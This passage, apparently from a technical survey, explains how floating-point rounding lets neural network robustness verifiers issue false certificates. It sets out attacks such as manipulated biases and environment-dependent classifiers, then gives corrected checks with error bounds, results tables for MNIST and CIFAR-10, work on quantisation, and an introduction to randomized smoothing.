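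Measuring that distance involves rounding too, so Jin and colleagues use two threat models. In the weak model, ordinary floating-point software computes the distance. In the strong model, a guaranteed upper bound on the distance must be within the radius. On the three-digit computer, the point (−0.0049, −0.0049) would count as a success only in the weak model. Its true distance is 1.421, outside the radius, but the computer rounds each coordinate's change from 1.0049 to 1.00 and gets a distance of 1.41. Many successes in the weak model may therefore be due only to errors in measuring the distance. The classifier's own rounding may contribute to successes even in the strong model, because Jin and colleagues ran the classifier in floating-point arithmetic.

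They tested 10,000 random linear classifiers for each input dimension up to 100. The success rate rose with the dimension and levelled off at around 50% in the weak model and 5% in the strong one. One would expect a ceiling of 50% if rounding raises the radius about half the time and lowers it otherwise.

For MNIST, they trained 45 linear support vector machines (SVMs), one for each pair of digits. In the weak model, the attack succeeded on up to 23.24% of the test images, with the highest rate for 1s against 5s. In the strong model, it succeeded on at most 0.16%, and on none for 34 of the 45 classifiers. The errors behind these successes are tiny. For one image, with pixel values from 0 to 255, the reported radius was 333.6087764918925 and the computed distance to the counterexample was 333.6087764918924.

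Neural network verifiers accept or reject a given radius rather than report one. Jin and colleagues therefore found an adversarial example for each test image, then had the verifier check the radius equal to that example's distance from the image. Since a counterexample exists at that radius, the verifier should always reject it.

| Verifier | Network | Wrongly certified |
|---|---|---|
| β-CROWN | one hidden neuron, 0s against 1s | 53 of 2,078 (2.6%) |
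| Mixed-integer solver (Gurobi) | 100 hidden neurons, ordinary training | 1,531 of 9,671 (15.8%) |
| Mixed-integer solver (Gurobi) | 100 hidden neurons, all hidden weights positive | 5,108 of 8,406 (60.8%) |

These tests used only the weak threat model. The attack advanced in steps of 10⁻⁵, so it usually overshot the boundary by far more than a double-precision rounding error. Gurobi's tolerances probably explain many of its failures. Jin and colleagues chose each radius to fit a known counterexample, so the percentages do not estimate how many certificates are false in normal use.

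Subtracting a small constant from every radius does not fix the problem in general, because rounding errors grow with the size of the numbers in the calculation. Jin and colleagues constructed a linear classifier with very large inputs and very small weights, for which the error in the radius reached about 1,000. That error was tiny relative to the radius, which was above 10¹⁶. But subtracting a fixed percentage also fails when w·x and b nearly cancel, because a small absolute error can then be larger than the margin.

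Jin and colleagues' remedy is interval arithmetic with outward rounding, in which the certifier reports the lower end of the radius's interval. On the three-digit computer, the norm lies between 1.41 and 1.42, so the lower end is 2/1.42, rounded down to 1.40. When they applied this to the random linear classifiers, the success rate fell to 0% in every dimension and under both threat models. They left more complex certifiers to future work.

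### Inputs at almost exactly ε from the boundary

Rounding in the network's execution can change the class only where the margin is close to zero. Jia and Rinard (2020) showed how to find such inputs for normally trained networks in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*. They attacked MIPVerify, the complete verifier that Zombori and colleagues later attacked with specially built networks.

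The method starts from a test image that the verifier certifies and makes it darker. The smallest margin in the ε-ball changes continuously with the brightness. It is positive for the original image, so if it is negative for some darker version, it must be barely positive at some brightness in between. A search narrows the brightness range until the verifier certifies the image at the upper end but rejects it at the lower end, less than 10⁻⁷ away. The darkened image is then almost exactly ε from the decision boundary.

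Jia and Rinard next need the point in the ball with the smallest margin, but a verifier returns no such point when it issues a certificate. They therefore use a slightly stricter test, which checks whether the margin stays above a threshold τ instead of above zero. They raise τ until the check fails and produces a counterexample to the stricter test. The margin of this image is within about 10⁻⁷ of the smallest possible. Finally, they change small patches of the image at random by up to 2 × 10⁻⁷ per pixel, never leaving the ball, and keep every change that lowers the computed margin. These changes hardly affect the exact margin, but they alter the rounding errors, which sometimes makes the computed margin negative.

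They tried this on 32 images each from MNIST (at an ℓ∞ distance of 0.1) and CIFAR-10 (at 2/255), with five implementations of the convolution. They found counterexamples in 82 of the 320 cases. In 18 of these, the point from the verifier was already a counterexample before any random changes. Winograd convolution, an especially fast algorithm with larger rounding errors, accounted for 32 of the 82. In many of the cases where they found no counterexample, the verifier ran out of time before the search came close enough to the boundary.

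Incomplete verifiers have some protection against this attack. CROWN's bounds are loose, so it tends to reject an input that is almost exactly ε from the boundary. CROWN certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the darkened ones.

This protection disappears if the attacker designs the network. Jia and Rinard built one with two scores, a neuron's output and the constant 10⁻⁷. They set the neuron's bias to cancel the largest sum the neuron can receive. In exact arithmetic, the neuron's output is therefore always 0, the constant is always the higher score, and CROWN certifies the input. In floating-point arithmetic the cancellation is imperfect, and they found inputs for all five implementations at which the neuron's output exceeded 10⁻⁷. The scores can be multiplied by 10⁷ to look normal, and splitting that multiplication into factors of 10 across several layers would make it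 less conspicuous.

Jia and Rinard warn against verifying at ε = 0.1 and then claiming robustness at 0.09999, because nothing guarantees that the verifier's error is smaller than the difference. They suggest restricting all activations to multiples of some number s₀ and all weights to multiples of s₁. Every exact result is then a multiple of s₀s₁. If s₀s₁ is more than twice the largest possible rounding error, rounding each result to the nearest multiple removes the error. This makes the deployed network match the verifier's model, but it requires a different kind of network.

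### False certificates from a certifier that does not round

Lipschitz certifiers also have some protection, because the Lipschitz constant L usually overestimates how fast the margin can fall. Murray tested whether this overestimate is enough to absorb the network's rounding errors, using Tobler and colleagues' verified certifier. That certifier calculates with exact fractions, so any false certificate had to come from the network's execution.

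The search began with an attack that crosses the decision boundary from a test image. It then narrowed down the line between the two points until it found an input whose certified radius contained a point with a different class. Murray stopped after 30 counterexamples for each of the three single-precision networks (MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10) and rechecked every one in exact arithmetic. The radii ranged from about 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶, far too small to matter in practice. They depend on the number format. They were between 10⁻¹⁶ and 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ in double precision, and between 4 × 10⁻⁴ and 9 × 10⁻³ in float16, a 16-bit format with 11 significant bits.

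Murray then searched at the radii people normally use: 0.3 for MNIST, 0.25 for Fashion MNIST and 0.141 for CIFAR-10. The search started from certified test images, considered only other images with 8-bit pixel values, and found no counterexamples. To refute such a certificate, the rounding errors in the two margins must together exceed the amount by which the original image passed the check plus the amount by which L·ε overestimates the actual fall in the margin. The rounding errors in these networks were much too small for that.

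An attacker who controls the weights can make the rounding errors larger. Murray added a bias of 10⁶ to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and gave the output layer biases that cancel it. In exact arithmetic, this changes almost nothing. But near 10⁶, single-precision numbers are 1/16 apart, so adding 10⁶ to a hidden value of 0.53 gives 1,000,000.5, and the remaining 0.03 is lost. More precision is lost when the output layer sums these large numbers. The rounding errors in the output grew by about six orders of magnitude.

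The Lipschitz constants do not depend on the biases, so the certifier could not detect the change. It still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at ε = 0.3, and the network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. For 24 of the certified images, Murray found a counterexample within the certified radius. There were 204 false certificates (2.5%) on Fashion MNIST with biases of 3 × 10⁶, and 370 (7.9%) on CIFAR-10 with biases of 4 × 10⁶. The real numbers may be higher, because the search can miss counterexamples.

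### Deriving a check that includes rounding

A larger Lipschitz constant would not solve the problem, because a network's floating-point execution is not a Lipschitz function in any useful sense. For example, (x + 10⁶) − 10⁶ equals x in exact arithmetic, but in single precision its output changes in steps of 1/16. At x = 1/32 it returns 0, and at the next larger single-precision number, only 4 × 10⁻⁹ away, it returns 0.0625. The output rises about 17 million times as fast as the input. Some Lipschitz constant does exist, because there are only finitely many single-precision numbers, but with a constant of 17 million the certifier would reject every input.

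Murray instead keeps the constant L of the exact network and bounds the rounding errors separately. Let m be the exact margin against a competing class and m̂ the margin that the deployed network computes. Suppose that m̂ and m differ by at most E_centre at the input x and by at most E_ball anywhere in the ε-ball. For every x′ in the ball,

m̂(x′) ≥ m(x′) − E_ball
≥ m(x) − L·ε − E_ball
≥ m̂(x) − E_centre − L·ε − E_ball.

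The middle step uses the Lipschitz constant, which is valid only for exact margins. The argument therefore has to switch from computed to exact margins at x′ and back again at x, and it pays for an error each time. The certifier issues a certificate if

m̂(x) − L·ε − (E_centre + E_ball) > 0

holds for every competing class.

The remaining step is to calculate the two errors. Beuzeville, Buttari and colleagues (2025) explain in *Deterministic and probabilistic rounding error analysis of neural networks in floating-point arithmetic* that the errors of n operations with unit roundoff u combine to at most γ = nu/(1 − nu), provided that nu is below 1. For 3,072 operations in single precision, γ is about 1.8 × 10⁻⁴. Murray uses the slightly smaller bound (1 + u)ⁿ − 1, which is valid for any n and covers sums of products in any order.

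The error is proportional to the sizes of the products, regardless of their signs. If two products are 3 and −3, their sum is 0, but the error allowance is based on the sum of their absolute values, 6. Murray's formulas therefore contain the norm of |W|, the weight matrix with each entry replaced by its absolute value, as well as the norm of W.

Two numbers per layer are enough to track the errors. The number r limits the length of the exact activation vector (the layer's outputs), and D limits how far the computed vector can be from it. They start at r₀ = ‖x‖ + ε and D₀ = 0. For a ReLU layer k with n inputs, weights W and biases b,

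rₖ = ‖W‖·rₖ₋₁ + ‖b‖

Dₖ = (‖W‖ + κ‖|W|‖)·Dₖ₋₁ + κ‖|W|‖·rₖ₋₁ + u‖b‖,

where κ = (1 + u)ⁿ⁺¹ − 1, which is close to (n + 1)u. A tiny allowance for underflow comes on top. The term with Dₖ₋₁ carries the earlier errors forward, and the others add the errors of the new layer. The last layer uses a similar formula for the difference between two scores, which gives E_ball. Starting from r₀ = ‖x‖ instead gives E_centre. At every layer, the certifier also has to check that no value can overflow, because the error bounds don't hold after an overflow.

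These formulas detect the manipulated MNIST network. Its last hidden layer has 128 neurons with biases of 10⁶, so r is at least 10⁶·√128, or 1.1 × 10⁷. Multiplying this by κ, which is 7.7 × 10⁻⁶, gives 87, so each of the two errors is at least 87 times the length of the relevant weight vector, more than any ordinary margin can cover. On all three manipulated networks, the new certifier issued no certificates at the usual radii. It also rejected all the counterexamples from the unmodified networks.

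Beuzeville and colleagues also derive smaller bounds that hold with high probability. If the rounding errors behave like random numbers with mean zero, n operations contribute an error proportional to √n rather than n. For 3,072 operations in single precision, the bound falls from 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.7 × 10⁻⁵, with a failure probability below 0.001%. In float16, nu is 1.5, so the worst-case formula no longer applies, but the probabilistic bound is about 0.15. A certificate cannot easily use such a bound, because the certificate has to hold for every input in the ball. An attacker can search for an input where the errors add up, as Jia and Rinard do by randomly changing image patches.

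### The cost in certified inputs

The corrected check is stricter, so it certifies fewer inputs. Murray measured this drop on six single-precision networks. HIGGS is a particle-physics dataset with 28 measurements per event, and the two EMNIST tasks use handwritten letters and digits.

| Dataset and ε (ℓ2) | Certified, exact-arithmetic check | Certified, corrected check | Corrected check with double-precision measurements |
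|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion MNIST, 0.25 | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.141 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |
| HIGGS, 0.1 | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes, 0.3 | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes, 0.3 | 77.75% | 74.06% | 76.24% |

The percentages include certified images that the network misclassifies. Verified robust accuracy (VRA), which excludes these images, fell on CIFAR-10 from 35.95% to 16.96%, or to 27.52% with measurements.

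The 62-class EMNIST network has the same hidden layers as the CIFAR-10 network but lost only 1.16 percentage points, so network size does not explain the large loss on CIFAR-10. Murray attributes the difference to the ratio of the input vector's length to ε, which is 207 for CIFAR-10 and 35 for EMNIST. Rounding errors grow with the input, while the Lipschitz term L·ε grows with the perturbation. On average, the allowance for rounding was 1.09 times the Lipschitz term on CIFAR-10 but only 0.08 times on EMNIST. Width does have some effect. On HIGGS, the loss rose from 0.42 to 5.93 points as the hidden layers grew from 128 to 1,024 neurons.

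The last column of the table shows how much of the loss a second, more precise run can recover. Before deployment, the certifier runs the same network on the same input in double precision and measures how far the single-precision activations are from the double-precision ones. Adding the tiny worst-case error of the double-precision run to this distance gives a valid and much smaller replacement for the last D in E_centre. This works only at x, because the certifier can't measure every point in the ball. For E_ball, it measures the length of each layer's activation vector at x and adds the largest change that a perturbation of size ε can cause. The resulting limits on length are usually far below the worst-case values of r, so the error bounds are smaller too.

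### Computing the norms in double precision

The corrected check needs upper bounds on the norms of W and |W| for every layer. Computing these with exact fractions, as Tobler and colleagues do, is very slow, so Murray ran Gram iteration in double precision and tracked its errors.

The slowest step, multiplying the matrix by its transpose, now runs in floating-point arithmetic, and the program computes an upper bound on the product's rounding error. For sums of 3,072 products, this bound is about 3 × 10⁻¹³ times the squared Frobenius norm, plus an underflow term. The program adds these error bounds to the result and otherwise follows Tobler and colleagues' procedure, so the final value cannot be below the true norm.

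A matrix and its transpose have the same norm, so the program can use the smaller of MᵀM and MMᵀ. For the first CIFAR-10 layer, the smaller product has 512 rows instead of 3,072. Computing all the norms for the CIFAR-10 network took 19.5 seconds, compared with tens of hours for exact fractions. On the three image networks, the two methods agreed to within a relative difference of 3.5 × 10⁻¹¹. The Frobenius norm alone would have been faster, but it overestimates the norm of each hidden layer by a factor of 4 to 16. Over a whole network, this would multiply L by 10⁴ to 10¹⁰ and leave nothing certified.

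### Comparison with ERAN

Murray knows of only one other public verifier, ERAN, that accounts for the network's rounding and can handle networks of this size. ERAN includes GPUPoly, a version of DeepPoly for graphics processors. The comparison required two adjustments.

The first concerns the norm, since ERAN certifies robustness to ℓ∞ changes and Murray's method certifies robustness to ℓ2 changes. Murray divided each ℓ2 radius by √n, where n is the number of input coordinates, so that ERAN's cube fits inside the ℓ2 ball. For MNIST, this gives an ℓ∞ radius of 0.0107. ERAN's task was therefore easier, because it only had to prove robustness on part of the ball.

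Murray also changed GPUPoly's code. GPUPoly allows for the network's rounding by widening each product by one unit in the last place of the number format it uses for its own calculations. To certify a single-precision network, it therefore has to run its whole analysis in single precision, where its own rounding errors accumulate until it certifies almost nothing. Murray kept the analysis in double precision and widened each product by the single-precision error. This version does not fully account for rounding in additions or in the input, so it is not a sound verifier for single-precision networks, but it errs in GPUPoly's favor.

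| Network | GPUPoly, exact network: VRA | GPUPoly as shipped, single precision | GPUPoly as modified, single precision | Murray, exact network | Murray, single precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.09% | 90.46% | 96.73% | 95.40% | 95.31% |
| Fashion MNIST | 49.43% | 0.02% | 17.49% | 79.54% | 79.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | 41.26% | 0.02% | 3.00% | 35.95% | 27.52% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 74.46% | 0.00% | 52.13% | 75.37% | 75.01% |
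| EMNIST, 47 classes | 54.54% | 0.00% | 0.69% | 71.25% | 70.06% |

Murray's single-precision figures include the double-precision measurements. GPUPoly adds an allowance for rounding at every product, which carries through all the later bounds, whereas Murray's check subtracts a single amount from the final margin. On CIFAR-10, GPUPoly certified more of the exact network but lost more than nine tenths of its VRA when it accounted for rounding. In double precision, neither tool lost any certificates.

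Murray's certifier took 2 to 16 milliseconds per input on a laptop processor, and the modified GPUPoly took 92 to 547 milliseconds on a data-centre graphics card. However, all of these networks were trained with a method that keeps Lipschitz constants small, which probably favours a Lipschitz certifier. GPUPoly might do better on networks trained for bound propagation.

### Limits of the corrected certifier

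The program handles only fully connected ReLU networks. The theory also covers other activation functions that introduce no rounding, such as the absolute value, and Murray expects it to extend to convolutions. It does not yet cover sigmoid or tanh, whose software implementations round. Beuzeville and colleagues' analysis covers these functions, but it bounds the error for one input rather than for every input in a ball.

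In float16, neither the certifier nor the modified GPUPoly accepted any inputs. This is a serious gap because low-precision formats are increasingly common and have the largest rounding errors. Many accelerators multiply in float16 but add the products in single precision, and Murray suggests modelling this behaviour to address the gap.

The guarantee also depends on unverified software. Murray proved the theory in Rocq, a proof assistant, assuming only standard facts about spectral norms. The certifier is a separate program of about 2,000 lines of Python. It reproduces the output of Tobler and colleagues' verified program for exact arithmetic, but its new parts have only been audited. Murray developed both the proofs and the program with the help of generative AI. Rocq checks the proofs regardless of who wrote them, but a bug in the Python code could still lead to a false certificate.

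### Rounding in honestly trained networks

Arguably, none of this matters for an honestly trained network that runs in single precision. Murray's experiments largely support this view, since they produced no counterexamples for unmodified networks at the usual radii. To find counterexamples, Jin and colleagues needed radii tailored to each image, and Jia and Rinard needed specially darkened images.

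The corrected check can prove that a certificate is true, which a failed search for a counterexample cannot. With double-precision measurements, it confirmed 9,565 of the 9,574 MNIST certificates from the exact-arithmetic check, so rounding could invalidate at most nine of them. It left 67 of 8,365 certificates unconfirmed on Fashion MNIST and 1,317 of 4,612 (29%) on CIFAR-10. The unconfirmed certificates may well all be true, but the only evidence for them is that an attack found no counterexample.

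The objection also assumes that the user knows how the network was produced. The exact-arithmetic check cannot establish this, because it gives practically the same results whether or not the network was manipulated. The objection also does not apply to lower precision, where Murray's largest float16 counterexample had a radius of 9 × 10⁻³, only about 16 times smaller than the usual test radius for CIFAR-10.

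According to *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, the problem of rounding in verifiers is "not fundamental", because developers can adapt their methods to account for it. Murray's corrected check does this with almost no loss on MNIST. But GPUPoly's single-precision mode, which its developers designed to account for the network's rounding, certified at most 0.02% of the images on four of the five networks.

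## Certified in one computing environment, run in another

Murray's corrected check requires the user to know which number format the deployed network uses. But people run the same weights on many combinations of hardware and software, and the network's scores differ slightly between them, so a proof for one environment may not hold in another.

### One set of weights, many networks

The environment affects a network's outputs mainly through the precision of the numbers and the order of the additions. PyTorch uses single precision (32-bit) by default, but specialised chips often use 16-bit or 8-bit formats. The order of additions varies because parallel processors split a long sum into partial sums, in a way that depends on the hardware, the software library and the batch size (the number of inputs processed together). An image can therefore get slightly different scores depending on whether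 the network processes it alone or with others.

Rounding can break a property of even a single activation function. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* gives the example of SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), which in exact arithmetic never decreases as x grows. In single precision, it returns 0.9375 at x = 15 but 0.93749994 at x = 15.00000286. For the second input, the denominator should be 16.00000286, but single precision cannot represent that number and rounds it up to 16.0000038, which makes the result too small.

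With several environments, the definition of robustness needs an extra condition. Let E be the set of environments in which the network may run, and write N_e(x′) for the scores it computes in environment e. To be practically sound, a verifier may certify class c at an input x only if

for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and every e in E: argmax N_e(x′) = c.

If the order of additions can vary randomly between runs, each possible order counts as a separate environment e. Theoretical soundness requires the same statement to hold only for the network computed in exact arithmetic.

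### When a computed range contains the deployed result

Interval arithmetic with outward rounding is the standard way to achieve theoretical soundness. Szász and colleagues proved that its bounds also hold for the deployed network if it follows the deployed order of operations, but not in general if the order differs.

The positive result holds because, when the verifier and the network perform the same additions in the same precision, the network's rounded result stays between the verifier's outward-rounded bounds at every step.

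The order in which a computer adds numbers can change the result. Szász (2026), in *On the Challenges of Sound Verification of Neural Networks*, gives the example of adding 2⁵³, 1 and 1 in double precision. Double-precision numbers just above 2⁵³ are 2 apart, and 2⁵³ + 1 rounds back to 2⁵³. Adding the 1s to 2⁵³ one at a time therefore gives 2⁵³, while adding them together first gives the exact total, 2⁵³ + 2.

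| Order of additions | Double-precision result | Range with outward rounding |
|---|---|---|
| (2⁵³ + 1) + 1 | 2⁵³ | 2⁵³ to 2⁵³ + 4 |
| (1 + 1) + 2⁵³ | 2⁵³ + 2 | exactly 2⁵³ + 2 |

If a verifier adds the two ones first, it gets a range containing a single number. This range is correct for exact arithmetic, but it excludes the result of a network that starts with the large number. If the class depended on whether the sum exceeded 2⁵³, the verifier would prove one class and the deployed network would return the other.

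A verifier that computes in higher precision than the deployed network can still exclude the network's actual result. In single precision, 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴, but a double-precision verifier computes exactly 2²⁴ + 1 and excludes 2²⁴. A single-precision verifier is sound for a network deployed in double precision if it rounds its ranges outward and both use the same order of operations. Every single-precision number is also a double-precision number, so the verifier's range contains the double-precision result.

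### Searching for the worst order

In the example above, the range for the first order also contains the result of the second. A certificate could therefore use the order that gives the most extreme result, but the number of orders to search grows extremely fast. There are 3 ways to add three numbers in pairs, more than 34 million ways to add ten, and about 8 × 10²¹ ways to add twenty. A neuron that takes an MNIST image as input adds 784 products.

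The search also can't treat each neuron separately. The rounding error of a sum depends on its terms, which vary over the ε-ball. An error that raises one neuron's output may raise or lower the margin, depending on the weights in later layers. Szász and colleagues suspect, but have not proved, that finding the extreme result is NP-hard.

Even if the conjecture about the exact worst case is true, a sound verifier needs only a safe limit. Murray's error bound, for instance, holds for every order of summation in a dot product and requires no search. For the sum in the table, this kind of bound allows an error of slightly more than 2, just enough to include 2⁵³. The resulting range is wider than necessary when the deployed order produces little error.

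### A classifier that depends on its environment

To test existing verifiers, Szász and colleagues altered an MNIST classifier so that its behaviour depends on the computing environment. They added a calculation whose result, like the sum above, differs between precisions or between orders of addition. One result leaves the classifier's behaviour unchanged, and the other makes it misclassify images. This network can fail on unmodified images, whereas Zombori and colleagues' network failed only if someone brightened a pixel.

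The altered network classified 98.11% of the test images correctly in some environments and 0.11% in others. Random guessing would get about 10% right, so noise alone doesn't explain the lower figure.

Szász and colleagues ran ten verifier configurations on the first 100 test images. One test network's output depended on numerical precision, while the others' depended on the order of additions, with some of these order effects harder for a verifier to detect. All ten configurations passed the easiest ordering test, but all failed the hardest one and the precision test. When the verifiers failed, they reported 94% to 97% robust accuracy, depending on the tool, for a network that misclassifies almost every image in the other environment. Passing the easiest test is therefore weak evidence that a verifier can handle a change of environment.

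This failure differs slightly from the false certificates in earlier sections. If the deployed network gives the same wrong class throughout the ε-ball, it is still locally robust, because nearby inputs do not change its answer. But the claim that every image in the ball receives the correct class is false, and the reported robust accuracy depends on that claim.

An attack run on the verifier's machine can't reveal the problem, because the network behaves normally there. Measuring accuracy on the deployed system would reveal it if the network fails on nearly every image, but might not if the network fails only on rare inputs.

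### Covering every order, or fixing one

One response is to build a verifier that covers every order of summation. Szász announced two in February 2026, FPSoundIBP and FPSoundSymbolic. Their algorithm accounts for how order affects floating-point sums, and according to Szász no other verifier can bound the outputs of these altered networks. Szász said the work was being prepared for publication and did not report the tools' speed or how many ordinary images they certify. The loss could be substantial, as it was for GPUPoly, which also accounts for the network's rounding.

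Another option is to restrict E to a single environment. The owner fixes the hardware, library version, number format, batch size and order of operations, and the verifier models them exactly. Interval arithmetic is then practically sound. But the owner has to give up optimisations that reorder sums, and any software update can invalidate the certificate. The verifier also needs details that the usual exchange format, ONNX, does not record.

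A C program specifies many of these details, including the number formats and the order of operations, so tools that find bugs in ordinary software can, in principle, verify the network as it will run. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* tested eight such tools on NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a collection of 912 small C programs, each with a property to prove or refute. The programs range from single activation functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters. Most of the correct answers were known in advance, for instance because the team could try every single-precision input to a function of one variable.

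Each tool had 15 minutes of processor time and 15 GB of memory per program. On average, the tools gave the correct answer for 11% of the programs and a wrong one for 3%, and reached no verdict on the rest.

| Type of program | Number | Correct, average of eight tools | Wrong, average of eight tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single layers | 86 | 42% | 4% |
| Activation functions | 57 | 25% | 16% |
| Mathematical functions | 58 | 16% | 14% |
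| Networks with a known Lipschitz constant | 108 | 9.8% | 0% |
| Networks that encode logical formulas | 96 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| Networks that approximate a polynomial | 96 | 6.6% | 0% |
| Hopfield networks, which repair corrupted patterns | 80 | 5.9% | 3.8% |
| Reinforcement-learning controllers | 296 | 3% | 0% |
| Probability-density networks | 35 | 0% | 0% |

The single layers have at most ten inputs. The last two groups come from the neural network verification competition, and their networks, with 64 to 512 neurons, are at the limit of what these tools can handle. CBMC gave the most correct answers, 371, but reported false bugs in 121 programs. Most of the wrong answers were false alarms like these. Only PeSCo classified faulty programs as safe. It did so ten times, always for networks that encode logical formulas.

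ESBMC, whose developers also built the benchmark, solved 162 programs without a wrong answer. It solved 16 of the 108 problems about networks with a known Lipschitz constant. Ten of those 16 were for the smallest networks, which have only four neurons per layer. For the larger networks, it found some counterexamples but no proofs of safety. ESBMC's 2025 version solved 231 programs but got ten wrong, and the 2026 version solved 114 with no wrong answers.

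Even a C program does not fully determine a network's output, because activation functions such as tanh call a mathematical library, and the C standard leaves the exact rounding of these functions to the implementation. When explicit code for them was added, two tools made far fewer mistakes, but two others produced mostly wrong answers.

A change of environment can invalidate counterexamples as well as proofs. When the team translated the competition's networks into C, it had to drop two of the 208 properties with known counterexamples, because none of the eleven counterexamples to those two worked in the C version.

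Some verifiers model floating-point arithmetic without going through C. FMIPVerify, for example, uses mixed-integer programming. Murray notes that its developers tested it on images reduced to 7 × 7 pixels and on networks about a tenth the size of those in his experiments.

### Networks that compute with integers

Fixed-point arithmetic avoids the ordering problem. It stores each number as an integer multiple of a fixed step, such as 1/256. Integer sums are exact, so their order doesn't matter. With 64-bit integers, 2⁵³ + 1 + 1 is 2⁵³ + 2 however the hardware groups the terms.

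This holds only while the sums fit the format. Some hardware clamps out-of-range results to the nearest limit. With 8-bit integers from −128 to 127, 100 + 100 − 100 then gives 27, because 200 becomes 127 before the subtraction. If the subtraction comes first, the result is 100. A proof must therefore either rule out overflow or model the clamping and the order of operations. It must also model how the network rounds values back to a few bits after each layer. *An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks*, by Mistry, Saha and Biswas, does this for processors that support only integer arithmetic, describing the network's behaviour bit by bit as a mixed-integer program.

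Converting a trained network to such a format is called quantisation, and it produces a new network that needs its own certificate. *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?* (2019) reports that analysing the real-number network often leads to false conclusions about the quantised one. This can matter even when nobody has tampered with the network. In one experiment in *Quantization with Guaranteed Floating-Point Neural Network Classifications* (Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen, 2025), converting a small MNIST classifier to 8 bits changed its classification of 1.34% of the test images, compared with 0.01% for 16 bits.

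Many quantised networks still use some floating-point arithmetic. In the scheme that Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen study, the weights and the inputs to each layer are integers, but the hardware adds up their products in floating point. With 8 bits, this is often harmless. No product exceeds 255 × 128 = 32,640 in size, and single precision represents every integer up to 2²⁴ exactly, so a sum of up to 514 products is exact in any order. With 12 bits, a single product can exceed 8 million, so the sum of just three may exceed 2²⁴ and be rounded.

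### Guaranteeing the original network's class

A quantised network doesn't need to reproduce the original's scores if it always chooses the same class. For each class, Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen's program, CoMPAQt, computes a limit on the margin by which the quantised network can choose that class when the original would choose another. The limit holds for every possible input, not only those near the test images. If the quantised network's margin is above the limit, both networks must choose the same class.

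At run time, the system starts with the 8-bit network and accepts its answer if the margin is large enough. Otherwise it tries 12 bits, then 16, and finally the original network. Averaged over the classes, the limits for the small MNIST classifier are:

| Precision | Limit on the margin | Test images above the limit | Test images with the same class as the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 1.85 | 13.95% | 98.66% |
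| 12 bits | 0.16 | 90.98% | 99.91% |
| 16 bits | 0.012 | 99.42% | 99.99% |

At 8 bits, most answers agree with the original network's, but few have a margin large enough to prove it, so the guarantee requires a lot of computation. For this classifier, it is more efficient to skip the 8-bit network and start with 12 bits, which reduces the computation for multiplications by a factor of about 3.2 compared with the original. The average reduction across all the experiments was a factor of 3.8. However, the device has to store several versions of the network, and the networks in these experiments were small, with two hidden layers of 50 neurons or two convolutional layers.

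Small disagreements can add up when a network makes repeated decisions. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen simulated 10,000 encounters between two aircraft in which a network chose the avoidance manoeuvres. With plain 8-bit networks, the aircraft's path differed from the original network's by 72,104 feet on average. With their correction, the paths were identical in every simulation.

A robustness certificate for the original network carries over to the corrected system if the two always agree, because both then give the same class throughout the ε-ball. But the proof accounts only for quantisation and otherwise assumes that both networks calculate with real numbers, so it ignores rounding errors in the remaining floating-point sums. It also relies on mixed-integer programming, so the solver's arithmetic has to be trustworthy.

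*Towards Bit Level Dominance Preserving Quantization of Neural Classifiers* pursues the same goal without a correction at run time. It determines in advance how much precision the quantized network needs to assign every input the same class as the original network does.

### Unsound verifier or wrong specification?

Arguably, a verifier that proves a true theorem about the real-number network has made no mistake, and the mistake lies in applying the theorem to a machine it does not describe. The neural network verification competition expects entrants to reason about the real-number network, and the ONNX files contain too little information about the deployment environment for them to do more. Tsao and Talbot also treat a network as a function on real numbers, and call their solver JET sound because its intervals contain every real-number solution.

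Keeping the two questions apart also lets one proof about the real-number network serve many environments, provided a separate analysis bounds how far each environment departs from exact arithmetic. Murray's corrected check works this way, although Murray leaves specialised hardware routines, and operations that a library merges into one step, to future work.

Szász and colleagues hold that verification should target the deployed network, because it is meant to guarantee the safety of the system people use. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* takes the same position and calls a model that hides number formats and optimisations "not acceptable in safety-critical applications". Someone who reads that a network is certified at ε = 0.1 will normally assume that the certificate covers the network they run, not an ideal version that no computer can execute.

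Both sides accept that the altered MNIST network fails in deployment, and they disagree largely about what the certificate covers. A certificate explicitly limited to exact arithmetic can be true even if the deployed network fails, but the user then needs further evidence about the deployment. An unqualified certificate of robustness is false if the deployed network has a counterexample. Specifying the number format, the software and the permitted orders of operations would remove the ambiguity.

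The wrong-specification defence is also weaker than it appears for many existing tools, because it assumes that they prove the theorem about the real-number network. Murray names seven verifiers, including α,β-CROWN and Marabou, that assume exact arithmetic in their own calculations as well as in the network's, so rounding can make their answers wrong even for the real-number network.

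## Randomized smoothing: invalid noise, sampling and statistics

Randomized smoothing certificates depend on the noise added to the input and on the statistics of the vote, rather than on Lipschitz constants or output bounds.

### From votes to a radius

Let f be an ordinary network, called the base classifier. The certifier adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate of an input x. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f is most likely to choose for such a noisy copy. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that if f chooses a class with probability at least p, and p is above 1/2, then g returns that class everywhere within the ℓ2 radius

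R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p).

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse function. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33.

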